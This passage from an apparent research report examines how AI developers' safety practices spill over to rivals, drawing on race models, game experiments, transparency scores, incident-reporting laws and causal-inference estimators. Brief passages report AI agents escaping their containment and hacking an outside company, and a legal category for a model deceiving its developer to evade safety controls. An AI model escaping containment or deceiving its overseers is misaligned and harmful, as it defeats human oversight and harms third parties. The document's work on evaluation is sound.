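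The difference can be small. In one example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A developer with a slight lead slows down until its rival catches up, then races again, while the rival races throughout. The developer that slows down earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If it could expect the rival to slow down too once they were level, slowing down would be the better choice.

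In this middle region, b could be zero or positive at the same levels of risk and profit, depending on what each developer expects the other to do. An evaluator therefore couldn't determine which it is from data on risk and profits alone. An evaluator could also be misled by measuring too early. Even under the pacing plan, a developer that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, so an early measurement would show a rival at full speed, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the leader's restraint had failed.

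Restraint is harder to sustain when developers can't see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, and the rival doesn't learn of the model until it is deployed. A developer can then race secretly for the length of the lag. If the threshold moves at half of full speed and the lag is six months, the developer gains a lead equal to three months of racing before its rival finds out, and the rival can't undo that lead by racing in response.

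When the risk is low, joint pacing fails however short the lag is. At intermediate risk, it lasts only if the lag is short enough, and when the risk is high enough, it can last with any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could help by making internal progress visible sooner. That would work only if the developer let the evaluator report what it saw.

In the model, the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the developers do, so a developer can be careful only by going slower. This reasonably describes a pause or a delayed release, but not a classifier that a developer can add without losing much time.

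### The prize and the number of rivals

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about rivals' responses. In their model, developers divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of them work, if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors "should respond by slowing down as well", which would make b positive.

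However, the commitment has to be convincing. A developer that can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, may get a weaker response than the developer in the model. As more companies join the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. A catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part, and taking part at least gives them a chance of winning.

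*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) works out when b is positive and when it is negative. In the model, each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps a stake worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. Finishing a year earlier multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize by about 2.5.

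Suppose that N identical developers are racing and one slows down slightly. Its rivals slow down too if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller than that. The slowdown makes each rival more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and less reason to hurry. But with three or more developers, an extra month's lead now also adds more to its chance of winning than it did before, which is a reason to go faster. The first consideration outweighs the second only if the prize is large enough compared with the stake.

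With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times the stake, with four more than 8 times, and with twelve more than 120 times. A model with two developers can therefore give too optimistic a picture of a larger industry. An evaluator would have to decide how many companies have a realistic chance of leading, which could be far fewer than the number that publish safety frameworks.

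Gan's main example has three developers and a prize worth exactly 3 times the stake, so rivals don't respond to a very small slowdown, though they do respond to larger ones.

| First developer's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk of catastrophe if only the first developer cuts back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
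| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

For every percentage point the first developer cuts from its research share, each rival cuts 0.10 points in the 10% case and 0.30 points in the 0.06% case. These ratios differ slightly from b because the two rivals also respond to each other. But since the ratios differ so much between the two cases, a slope measured from a modest change in practice could be a poor guide to the effect of a drastic one. Even in the drastic case, one developer's restraint reduces risk by only 27% as much as a rule binding all three would.

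The percentages illustrate a scenario and are not estimates for real companies. Gan takes the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that developers choose to spend half their computing power on research. The sign would still depend on the prize and the number of rivals if these figures were different, but this result assumes that the developers start out identical.

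A developer may also become safer in one respect and less safe in another. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive at all three developers would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if they kept the same research share. But they respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. A rival could similarly copy a safeguard and then use the added protection to justify an earlier release. An evaluator would have to check both safeguards and release dates to see that the rival had matched the practice in one respect and undercut it in the other.

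Developers also learn from each other's releases, which can change whether a rival matches a safety practice or undercuts it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two developers that each decide whether to release a possibly unsafe technology now or test it privately and release it later. Releasing first wins a larger market share, but it also helps the other developer learn whether its own technology is safe, to the extent that the two technologies carry similar risks.

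If developers learn more from private testing than from watching a rival's release, a release by one makes the other more eager to release early. Holding back would therefore make the rival more willing to wait, and b would be positive. If they learn more from watching the rival, each would prefer that the other go first. A developer that held back would then deny its rival that information, which could give the rival more reason to release early. An evaluator could look for evidence of how much developers learn from each other's launches compared with their own tests.

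Even the effect of adding competitors depends on the model. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. They all choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels are equilibria. Competition between two players is enough to create the danger, but adding more players makes the outcome less reckless. In Polborn's 2026 paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, adding competitors makes the outcome riskier.

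### An experiment with human players

These models assume that developers calculate what is best for them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed what people did in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice.

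Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points right away, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

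The data did not support the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players were no more likely to choose Safe with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured before the race, did not predict their choices. The researchers then explored other possible explanations for the results. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions made from the second round onwards by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

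The most consistent predictor in these regressions was the opponent's previous choice. In the fullest logistic regression, an Unsafe choice by the opponent had a coefficient of 0.607 (standard error 0.192). This is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.84, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.26 to 2.67. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent chose Safe would have about a 65% chance after the opponent chose Unsafe. This odds ratio applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves and whose lead or deficit was average.

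If the opponent's choice caused this difference, players were matching each other and b was positive. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficient as a causal effect, because they assigned the level of risk but not the opponent's moves. The opponent's last choice depended on everything that had happened in the race so far, including the player's own choices. A stronger test would pair each player with an opponent whose moves the researchers chose at random.

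The type of regression they preregistered also gives a weaker result. It allows for some pairs being more inclined than others to play Unsafe throughout the race, and its coefficient on the opponent's previous choice is 0.282 (an odds ratio of about 1.33, p = 0.057). Part of the larger association may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from players responding to each other.

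The evidence about falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is less consistent. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but the p-value was 0.048 in one version of the regression and 0.113 in another. In a simpler version, the association was reversed. If the effect is real, a developer that gains a lead because its rival slows down may become more careful, which would also make b positive.

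The race differs from AI development in ways that affect b. A player's Unsafe choices could never cause a disaster for the opponent, so the players lacked the shared danger that makes restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The race also had only two players, and Gan's model always gives a positive response in that case. And people playing for a few minutes may not behave like companies with boards, investors and months to decide.

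### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same two-player race with seven AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people.

The models also differed in how they responded to their opponents. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after an opponent had done so, but in several models this association was weak or reversed. In others the researchers could not estimate it reliably because each model almost always made the same choice. The opponent's last move best predicted Claude Sonnet 5's choices, while the gap in progress best predicted GPT-5-nano's.

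The researchers extended the game to between three and five players and found no consistent effect of adding competitors. GPT-5-nano usually took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%).

The models also probably did not always understand the race. The researchers tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. An evaluator who simulated rivals with language models could thus get a positive or negative b depending on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt.

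Neither the theory nor these experiments settle the sign of b for AI developers, so an evaluator should not assume it and should allow it to differ between rivals and between practices. A method that can detect only imitation would miss a rival that responds by speeding up, and one that averages over all rivals could show no effect when some match the adopter and others undercut it. Even with a method that avoids both problems, b is hard to estimate from what developers do, because they respond to the same events as well as to each other.

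## Choosing the effect to estimate and the outcomes to count

Before choosing a method, an evaluator has to decide which effect to estimate and which outcomes to count. One option is the effect of developer A's practice on A's own safety, and another is its effect on the safety of a rival, B. The effect on B is harder to estimate because B's incidents can change when B changes its own practice or when people who misuse AI move from A's models to B's.

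### The effects in notation

For two similar developers, Y(own, rival) is the number of incidents one of them has in a year. Here, "own" is 1 if that developer has the practice and 0 if it doesn't, and "rival" is coded the same way for the other developer.

| | Rival lacks the practice | Rival has the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Developer lacks the practice | Y(0,0) = 10 | Y(0,1) = 11 |
| Developer has the practice | Y(1,0) = 6 | Y(1,1) = 7 |

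The practice prevents four incidents at any developer that adopts it. It also adds one at the other developer, because some of the people it turns away go there instead.

At first neither developer has the practice, so each has 10 incidents. Then A adopts it. Suppose that B copies A with probability p = 0.5, and that B would never have adopted the practice otherwise. B will have 11 incidents if it doesn't copy and 7 if it does, so its expected number is 9. The effect on B has two parts:

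[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + p × [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] = 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1

The first part is the displaced misuse, which reaches B even if B changes nothing, and the second is B's copying. A will have 6 incidents if B doesn't copy and 7 if it does, or 6.5 on average. The industry total therefore falls from 20 to 15.5.

| Effect | How to calculate it | Value | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | −4 | Whether a developer should adopt the practice for its own sake |
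| Spillover effect | B's expected incidents after A adopts, minus Y(0,0) | −1 | Whether A should count its influence on B as a reason to go first |
| Industry-wide effect | Expected total after A adopts, minus 2 × Y(0,0) | −4.5 | Whether a government or funder should help one developer go first |
| Effect of a rule for both | 2 × Y(1,1) − 2 × Y(0,0) | −6 | Whether legislators should require the practice |

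The direct and spillover effects add up to −5, but the industry-wide effect is −4.5, because the direct effect leaves out what happens to A when B responds. B copies A half the time, and each time it does, misuse that moves back to A causes one more incident there, or 0.5 on average. An evaluator who wants the industry-wide effect should therefore compare industry totals or add this 0.5 to the direct effect before summing.

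A rule that binds both developers prevents more incidents than A's voluntary adoption does, because B might not copy A. An evaluator who studied only voluntary adoption would therefore underestimate what a law could achieve here. If B were certain to copy A, the rule and A's adoption would have the same effect.

In this example the direct effect is −4 whether or not B has the practice. If a safeguard worked better once both developers had it, there would be two direct effects, and the evaluator would have to say which one they were reporting.

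### Copying and displaced incidents

B's incidents say little about how often B copies. The table shows what happens as p changes.

| Probability that B copies | B's expected incidents | A's expected incidents | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 6.25 | 16.25 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 14 |

When p is 0.25, B's expected number of incidents is the same as before A adopted the practice. An evaluator who looked only at incidents would conclude that A had no effect on B, although A had given B a one-in-four chance of adopting a practice it would otherwise have ignored. When p is 0.5, the expected number falls by one, but an evaluator couldn't tell from that alone that there is an even chance B has changed how it works.

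The evaluator should therefore record B's practice as a separate outcome. With both records, they could compare rivals that copied with rivals that didn't, though the two groups may also differ in other ways.

The length of the study matters too, because misuse can move to a rival much faster than the rival copies A's safety commitments. A one-month study could find that A had made B less safe, while a two-year study of the same developers could find the opposite. The evaluator should choose the period before seeing the data and report the early and late effects separately.

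The probability of copying must also include only the increase caused by A's adoption. If B had a 30% chance of adopting the practice that year anyway, perhaps because a new law was coming, and A's adoption raised that chance to 50%, A's effect is 20 percentage points. Counting every later adopter as a copier would overstate A's effect.

### Commitments

Commitments are the easiest outcomes to record because developers publish them, usually with a date. The measured effect depends on how closely the evaluator reads them. Of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, eleven covered chemical or biological weapons in some form, but only six covered the automation of AI research. A rival might copy what A promises about biological weapons and ignore what it promises about automated research. An evaluator who recorded only whether each company had a framework would count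 that as a complete copy.

Rivals' releases can also affect two commitments about the same danger differently. OpenAI judges how much its model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, so later releases by rivals don't change the baseline. Meta sets its thresholds by how far its AI would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If Meta counts rivals' models among the alternatives, a rival's release of a dangerous model could bring Meta's own model back under the threshold. Meta could then weaken its safeguards without changing its policy.

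A company's commitments and practices can also change independently. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it kept its existing safeguards. A company can instead leave a promise in place without keeping it. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. An evaluator who assumed that OpenAI's practice matched its policy would have missed this dispute.

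### Scores for what developers do

Several groups have tried to score developers' conduct. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight promises that companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest.

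*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much companies disclose about their models, from training data to effects on users. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers safety more broadly and relies on the judgement of seven experts.

| | Wang and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 13 | 9 |
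| Indicators | 30 | 100 | 37 |
| Evidence | Companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 | Reports by the companies or the index team | Public material and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 |
| Average | 53% | 41 out of 100 | 1.27, where an A is 4.0 |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | IBM, 95 | Anthropic, 2.66 (C+) |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Mistral, 0.33 (F) |

When Wang and colleagues give a company a zero on one of the White House commitments, they mean that they found insufficient public evidence that the company kept it. The company may still have done so. This matters most for the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (One paragraph of the paper gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the companies' individual scores.) A company might have good security and keep quiet about it, since the details could help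 a thief.

High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated content, partly because those that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The researchers also gave companies credit for a constructive step even when their other conduct conflicted with it. Meta, for example, received a pass for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

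The main limitation for a study of spillovers is that Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so they can't show whether a company changed after it made the promises or whether one company moved before another. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Members might have learned from each other, and the forum has published technical reports partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. But the members include the largest AI developers, which may have had better practices, or published more about them, before they joined.

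Wan and colleagues' transparency index can be compared with earlier editions. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Someone looking for spillovers might read the fall as a sign that companies became more secretive because their rivals did.

Much of the fall in scores could come from changes in how companies were scored. The index's team changed the indicators in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy, according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The team wrote the initial reports for six companies itself, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both written their own in 2024. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher, so part of Mistral's 37-point fall may be due to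 the change in who wrote its report.

Some of the change is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was one of the highest scorers. An evaluator could look for more cases like this by applying the same indicators to every year's documents.

The index may also change the behaviour it measures. In 2024, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators when they wrote their reports. Several developers could therefore disclose more in the same month because the same researchers asked them to, without having influenced one another. Similar incentives may also explain why Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies may want to avoid very low scores but gain little from very high ones.

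The Future of Life Institute's index covers some things that public documents leave out, because the institute also asks companies about matters such as whistleblower protections. The index relies on the companies to answer accurately, and its reviewers decide for themselves how to weigh the evidence. The institute has published four editions since 2024, so an evaluator can follow some companies over time.

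The overall grades are too broad to show whether a rival copied a particular practice. Anthropic received a C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, although it dropped its promise to pause between those dates. The written findings are more useful. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledge conditional on what competitors do.

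An evaluator would expect this pattern if developers were following each other's retreat, but also if all four faced the same commercial pressure. To distinguish these explanations, the evaluator would need the date of each change, the drafts that preceded it, and preferably interviews with the people who made the decision.

An evaluator can test models directly, without relying on what companies disclose. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting around them. Such tests could show that a rival's model had begun refusing the same requests as A's. They couldn't show how well the rival protects its weights or what it does with models it hasn't released. The index began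 only on 1 December 2026, so for earlier periods an evaluator would have to run the tests on old models, if they were still available.

Public information about developers' practices may become scarcer. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. Practices could then spread between developers while outside evaluators see less evidence of it.

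A study of copying should track a few specific practices that some rivals lack at the start, rather than a total score. All sixteen companies in Wang and colleagues' study reported their models' capabilities, for example, so scores on that indicator could not rise.

### Records of incidents

Even a perfect record of practices wouldn't show whether they prevent harm. For that, an evaluator needs incidents.

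Public databases are the easiest source to obtain. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, many of them from the press, and its editors group reports about the same event. The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents by automatically sorting news articles. Both cover many kinds of harm, including fraud and fake videos, that have little to do with frontier safety frameworks. A news story about a fake video may not identify the software behind it, so it can be hard to tell which developer's model was involved. Journalists may also write more about famous companies or those that have recently had an accident.

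Legally required reports should be more consistent. Under California's Senate Bill 53, developers of frontier models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The National Law Review lists the main kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
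- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around safety controls

California's AI safety law sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a catastrophic risk is one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the event didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. An evaluator who counted only legally reportable incidents would have left it out.

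The public will also learn little from the reports. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the office to send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting by 1 January 2027. But CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, reports that the state will anonymise it, so readers won't be able to connect incidents with particular models. At most, an evaluator could use it to follow the industry total. In the example with two developers, they would see the total fall from 20 incidents to 15.5 without knowing how many happened at A or B. State officials who hold the original reports could count each developer's incidents separately.

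New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the day California's first report is due. The Paypers, a business news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A shorter deadline may produce more reports of events that turn out to be minor. A developer may also report the same event in both states, so an evaluator who combined the records would have to remove duplicates. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with one that Illinois has passed.

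The rules may soon change. OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law after the Hugging Face hack, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, also argues that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The set of companies that must report could also change, because the state is collecting comments on the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" through the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

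If California lowered its reporting threshold in the year after developer A adopted a practice, reports could rise at every developer even as the models became safer. To make counts comparable over time, an evaluator should keep a description of each event and classify all events under one definition. This is possible only for events that someone recorded at the time, and events below the old threshold may have left no record.

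### Why the number of incidents can mislead

Even with a fixed definition, small incident counts vary by chance. If incidents happen independently and a developer averages 10 a year, it would have between 7 and 13 in about three years out of four. A spillover that prevents one incident a year is therefore very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 10 to 9 at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 150 developer-years of data before A's adoption and another 150 after it. With eleven rivals, that means more than 13 years on each side, even if the rivals' results were independent of one another.

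The change in rivals' practice is much easier to detect. If each of the eleven rivals had a 50% chance of copying A and would not otherwise have adopted the practice, the evaluator would expect five or six of them to adopt it.

The most serious incidents are rarer still. If each of twelve developers had one every ten years on average, the industry would have none in about 30% of years. A practice that halved the risk everywhere would raise that to 55%. A single year without one is therefore weak evidence that a practice works. Including less serious incidents gives evaluators more data, but a practice that prevents small failures may do little about large ones, so evaluators should report each level of severity separately.

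Growing use can also make the number of incidents rise while the rate falls. If A's incidents rise from 10 to 12 while its users increase from 100 million to 200 million, incidents per million users fall from 0.10 to 0.06. The rate is better for judging how safe A's product is, and the number for judging how much harm it causes. The trend in the rate can also depend on the denominator. An AI agent that works for hours has more opportunities to cause harm than a chatbot that answers one question, so incidents per user could rise while incidents per task fell.

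Dividing incidents by use can remove part of the spillover from the estimate. Suppose A's stricter safeguards annoy some customers, who move to B. B's use grows by 10% and its incidents rise from 10 to 11. B's rate hasn't changed, but A's decision has led to an extra incident there. The evaluator should report both the number of incidents and the rate, and treat the movement of customers as an outcome in itself.

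A good safety practice can also increase the number of *reported* incidents, because developers that monitor their models more closely find more problems. Suppose developer A has 10 incidents a year and detects 40% of them, so it reports 4. It then adopts a practice that reduces incidents to 6 a year and raises the detection rate to 80%. It now reports 4.8 a year on average, 20% more than before, even though incidents have fallen by 40%.

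The same thing can happen at a rival. If B copies only A's monitoring, it may still have 10 incidents but report 8 of them instead of 4. An evaluator who relied on these reports would conclude that A's practice had made B twice as dangerous.

One remedy is to record how each incident was discovered and give more weight to those that outsiders would have noticed anyway, such as a break-in discovered by its victim. California's reports may not be detailed enough for this. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal research site, a report must include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. None of these items covers how the developer found the incident or how many people were using the model. Members of the public can also submit reports, which gives the state some information that doesn't depend on a developer's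 monitoring. For incidents inside a company, an evaluator would need the developer's records to tell whether its models had become less safe or its staff had got better at finding problems.

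## Exposure mappings: describing what each rival is exposed to

To measure a spillover on the chosen outcome, an evaluator needs some rivals that were exposed to an adoption and some that weren't. Sorting rivals into these two groups is hard because developer B might respond to A's adoption but not to C's, or only when both A and C adopt. With six developers, B has 2^6 = 64 potential outcomes, one for each pattern of adoption, and the evaluator sees only one.

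Watching the developers for longer adds little information. If they adopt the practice one at a time and never drop it, six developers pass through only seven of the 64 possible adoption patterns, and twelve pass through only 13 of 4,096. Each new pattern also appears later, when other things have changed.

The evaluator therefore has to treat many patterns as equivalent. An *exposure mapping* is a rule for doing this. It reduces everyone's treatments to the few facts the evaluator believes matter for one unit, such as whether a close rival has adopted the commitment. *Estimating average causal effects under general interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2017) provides the standard way to estimate effects with such a rule.

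### How the method works

Aronow and Samii demonstrate the method on an experiment in American middle schools. Researchers randomly chose 28 of 56 schools to host a programme against bullying and other conflict, then randomly chose half of the eligible students there to take part. The researchers also asked students whom they spent time with. At the end of the year, students reported whether they had worn a wristband that the programme gave out as a sign of support.

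In principle, a student's decision to wear a wristband could depend on exactly which schoolmates took part in the programme. Aronow and Samii's mapping keeps only three facts: whether the school hosted the programme, whether the student took part, and whether at least one friend did. This leaves five possible exposures. Almost no eligible students in schools without the programme wore a wristband, so the table uses that exposure as the baseline for the other four.

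| Exposure | Increase in share wearing a wristband (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Student and a friend took part | 29.9 | 26.0 to 33.8 |
| Student took part, no friend did | 30.5 | 2.9 to 58.1 |
| A friend took part, student did not | 15.4 | 9.7 to 21.1 |
| Neither took part, but the school hosted the programme | 5.7 | −6.5 to 17.9 |

The spillover from a friend was about half as large as the effect of taking part.

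To get these estimates, Aronow and Samii first calculate how likely each student was to receive each exposure. They know the probability of every pattern of treatments because the researchers assigned them at random. The probability that student i receives exposure d, written π_i(d), is the sum of the probabilities of all the patterns that would produce it. The average outcome under exposure d is then

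(1/N) × Σ Y_i / π_i(d)

where N is the number of students and the sum covers only those who received exposure d. This is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which comes from survey sampling. A student who had a one-in-four chance of the exposure counts as four students, standing in for others who could have received it but didn't. The effect of one exposure compared with another is the difference between their two averages.

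The weights matter because some units are more likely to be exposed than others. Aronow and Samii simulated a programme that spread between friends in real school networks and affected how many after-school activities students joined. Having a friend in the programme added about half an activity on average. A simple comparison of students with and without such a friend overstated this effect by 0.42 activities, because students with many friends were more likely to have one in the programme and also tended to join more activities regardless of it. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator had no noticeable bias. Similarly, a developer with many close competitors might be more exposed to rivals' practices and also have unusual practices of its own.

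The method also requires *positivity*, meaning that each unit must have had some chance of receiving each exposure in the comparison. An evaluator has to leave out any unit that had none, so Aronow and Samii analysed only the 2,050 students who were eligible to take part. A very small chance is also a problem. In their simulation, one student had 39 friends and a 0.067% chance of being in the programme while none of those friends were. If that had happened, the student would have counted as about 1,500 people.

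### Six developers and one adopter

Suppose six developers, A to F, agree to an experiment. One of them, chosen by rolling a die, adopts a safety practice, and the evaluator measures how many weeks each developer then spends testing its next model. The chances of each exposure depend on the mapping. Under one mapping, a developer is exposed if any rival adopts the practice. Under the other, the developers form a ring, and a developer is exposed only if one of its two neighbours adopts the practice.

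| Exposure | Chance if any rival counts | Chance if only two close rivals count |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Exposed to a rival's adoption | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| Unexposed | 0 | 1/2 |

If a developer counts as exposed whenever any rival adopts a safety commitment, positivity fails. Some developer always adopts one, so every other developer is exposed, and the evaluator has no unexposed non-adopters to compare them with. A second adopter wouldn't change this.

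Suppose A adopts, its neighbours B and F test for 7 and 9 weeks, and C, D and E test for 5, 6 and 4 weeks. The ring lets the evaluator compare A's neighbours with the other three.

Exposed: (1/6) × (7 + 9) / (1/3) = 8 weeks

Unexposed: (1/6) × (5 + 6 + 4) / (1/2) = 5 weeks

The estimated spillover is 3 weeks. The experiment and its results are the same under either mapping, so the evaluator can calculate this effect with the ring only because they assume A has no influence on C, D and E. That assumption would be hard to defend if A published its practice and all five rivals read it.

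The estimate is also very uncertain. There are only six possible adopters, so even if the practice has no effect on anyone, there is a one-in-six chance that A's neighbours would stand out more than any other developer's. A randomisation test, which compares the result with those the other possible adopters would have given, therefore can't produce a p-value below 1/6 (about 0.17). Aronow and Samii's usual confidence intervals don't solve this, because they require many units and can fail if changing one unit's treatment changes the exposure of all the others.

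Adding a chance that nobody adopts would give the first mapping positivity and make an estimate possible in principle, but the evaluator also needs both exposures to occur. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there will be an adopter, and a die then decides who it is. Each developer now has a 1/12 chance of being the adopter, a 5/12 chance of being exposed and a 1/2 chance of being unexposed, so positivity holds. But on any one toss, either all the non-adopters are exposed or nobody is. If every developer would test for 6 weeks whatever happened, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is +12 weeks when there is an adopter and −12 weeks when there isn't. These average to the correct answer, zero, but the evaluator has only one toss and will be wrong by 12 weeks either way.

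Real developers aren't chosen at random to adopt first, so the evaluator also has to estimate each developer's probability of doing so. These probabilities can change the estimated spillover a lot. Suppose A had a 90% chance of being the first adopter and each of the others had a 2% chance. A's neighbours would then each have a 92% chance of being exposed, and C, D and E would each have a 94% chance of being unexposed. With the same test results as before, the estimated spillover falls from 3 weeks to 0.24 weeks.

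The estimate falls because the formula is designed to be right on average over everything that could have happened. If C had gone first, D's result would have counted 25 times, and that rare large figure would have balanced the usual small ones. Aronow and Samii also describe a refinement called the Hájek estimator, which divides by the total of the weights and is usually more stable. It gives 3 weeks again, but here that is just the difference between A's neighbours and everyone else. We can learn little from it about how D would respond to an adoption by C, because C was very unlikely to go first.

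Even good estimates of these probabilities would not be enough, because outside an experiment the evaluator must also account for anything that affects both who adopts the practice and what the outcomes would be, as Bhadra and Schweinberger explain. If A adopted the practice when it did because B and F were already considering it, B and F might have increased their testing even if A had not adopted it.

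### Mappings for real developers

Frontier developers have no obvious ring of neighbors, so the evaluator has to choose a mapping based on how a safety commitment is likely to affect rivals. Each mapping would require different data.

| What counts as exposure | Main assumption | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rivals that have adopted | It doesn't matter which ones | The date each developer adopted |
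| Whether the leading developer has adopted | No other rival matters | Adoption dates and a dated ranking of developers |
| Customers shared with the adopter | More shared customers mean more influence | Which AI providers businesses used before the adoption |
| Candidates and staff shared with the adopter | More competition for staff means more influence | Job histories and records of declined offers |
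| The best safeguard at any rival | Only the most careful rival matters | Dated evidence about each developer's safeguards |

The number of adopters among a developer's rivals is the easiest measure of exposure to record, but at any given time it is the same for every non-adopter. If three of twelve developers have adopted a practice, each of the other nine has three adopters among its rivals, and each adopter has two. For non-adopters, the count changes only over time, so an evaluator who used it would be comparing earlier years with later ones, when the law and the technology may also have changed.

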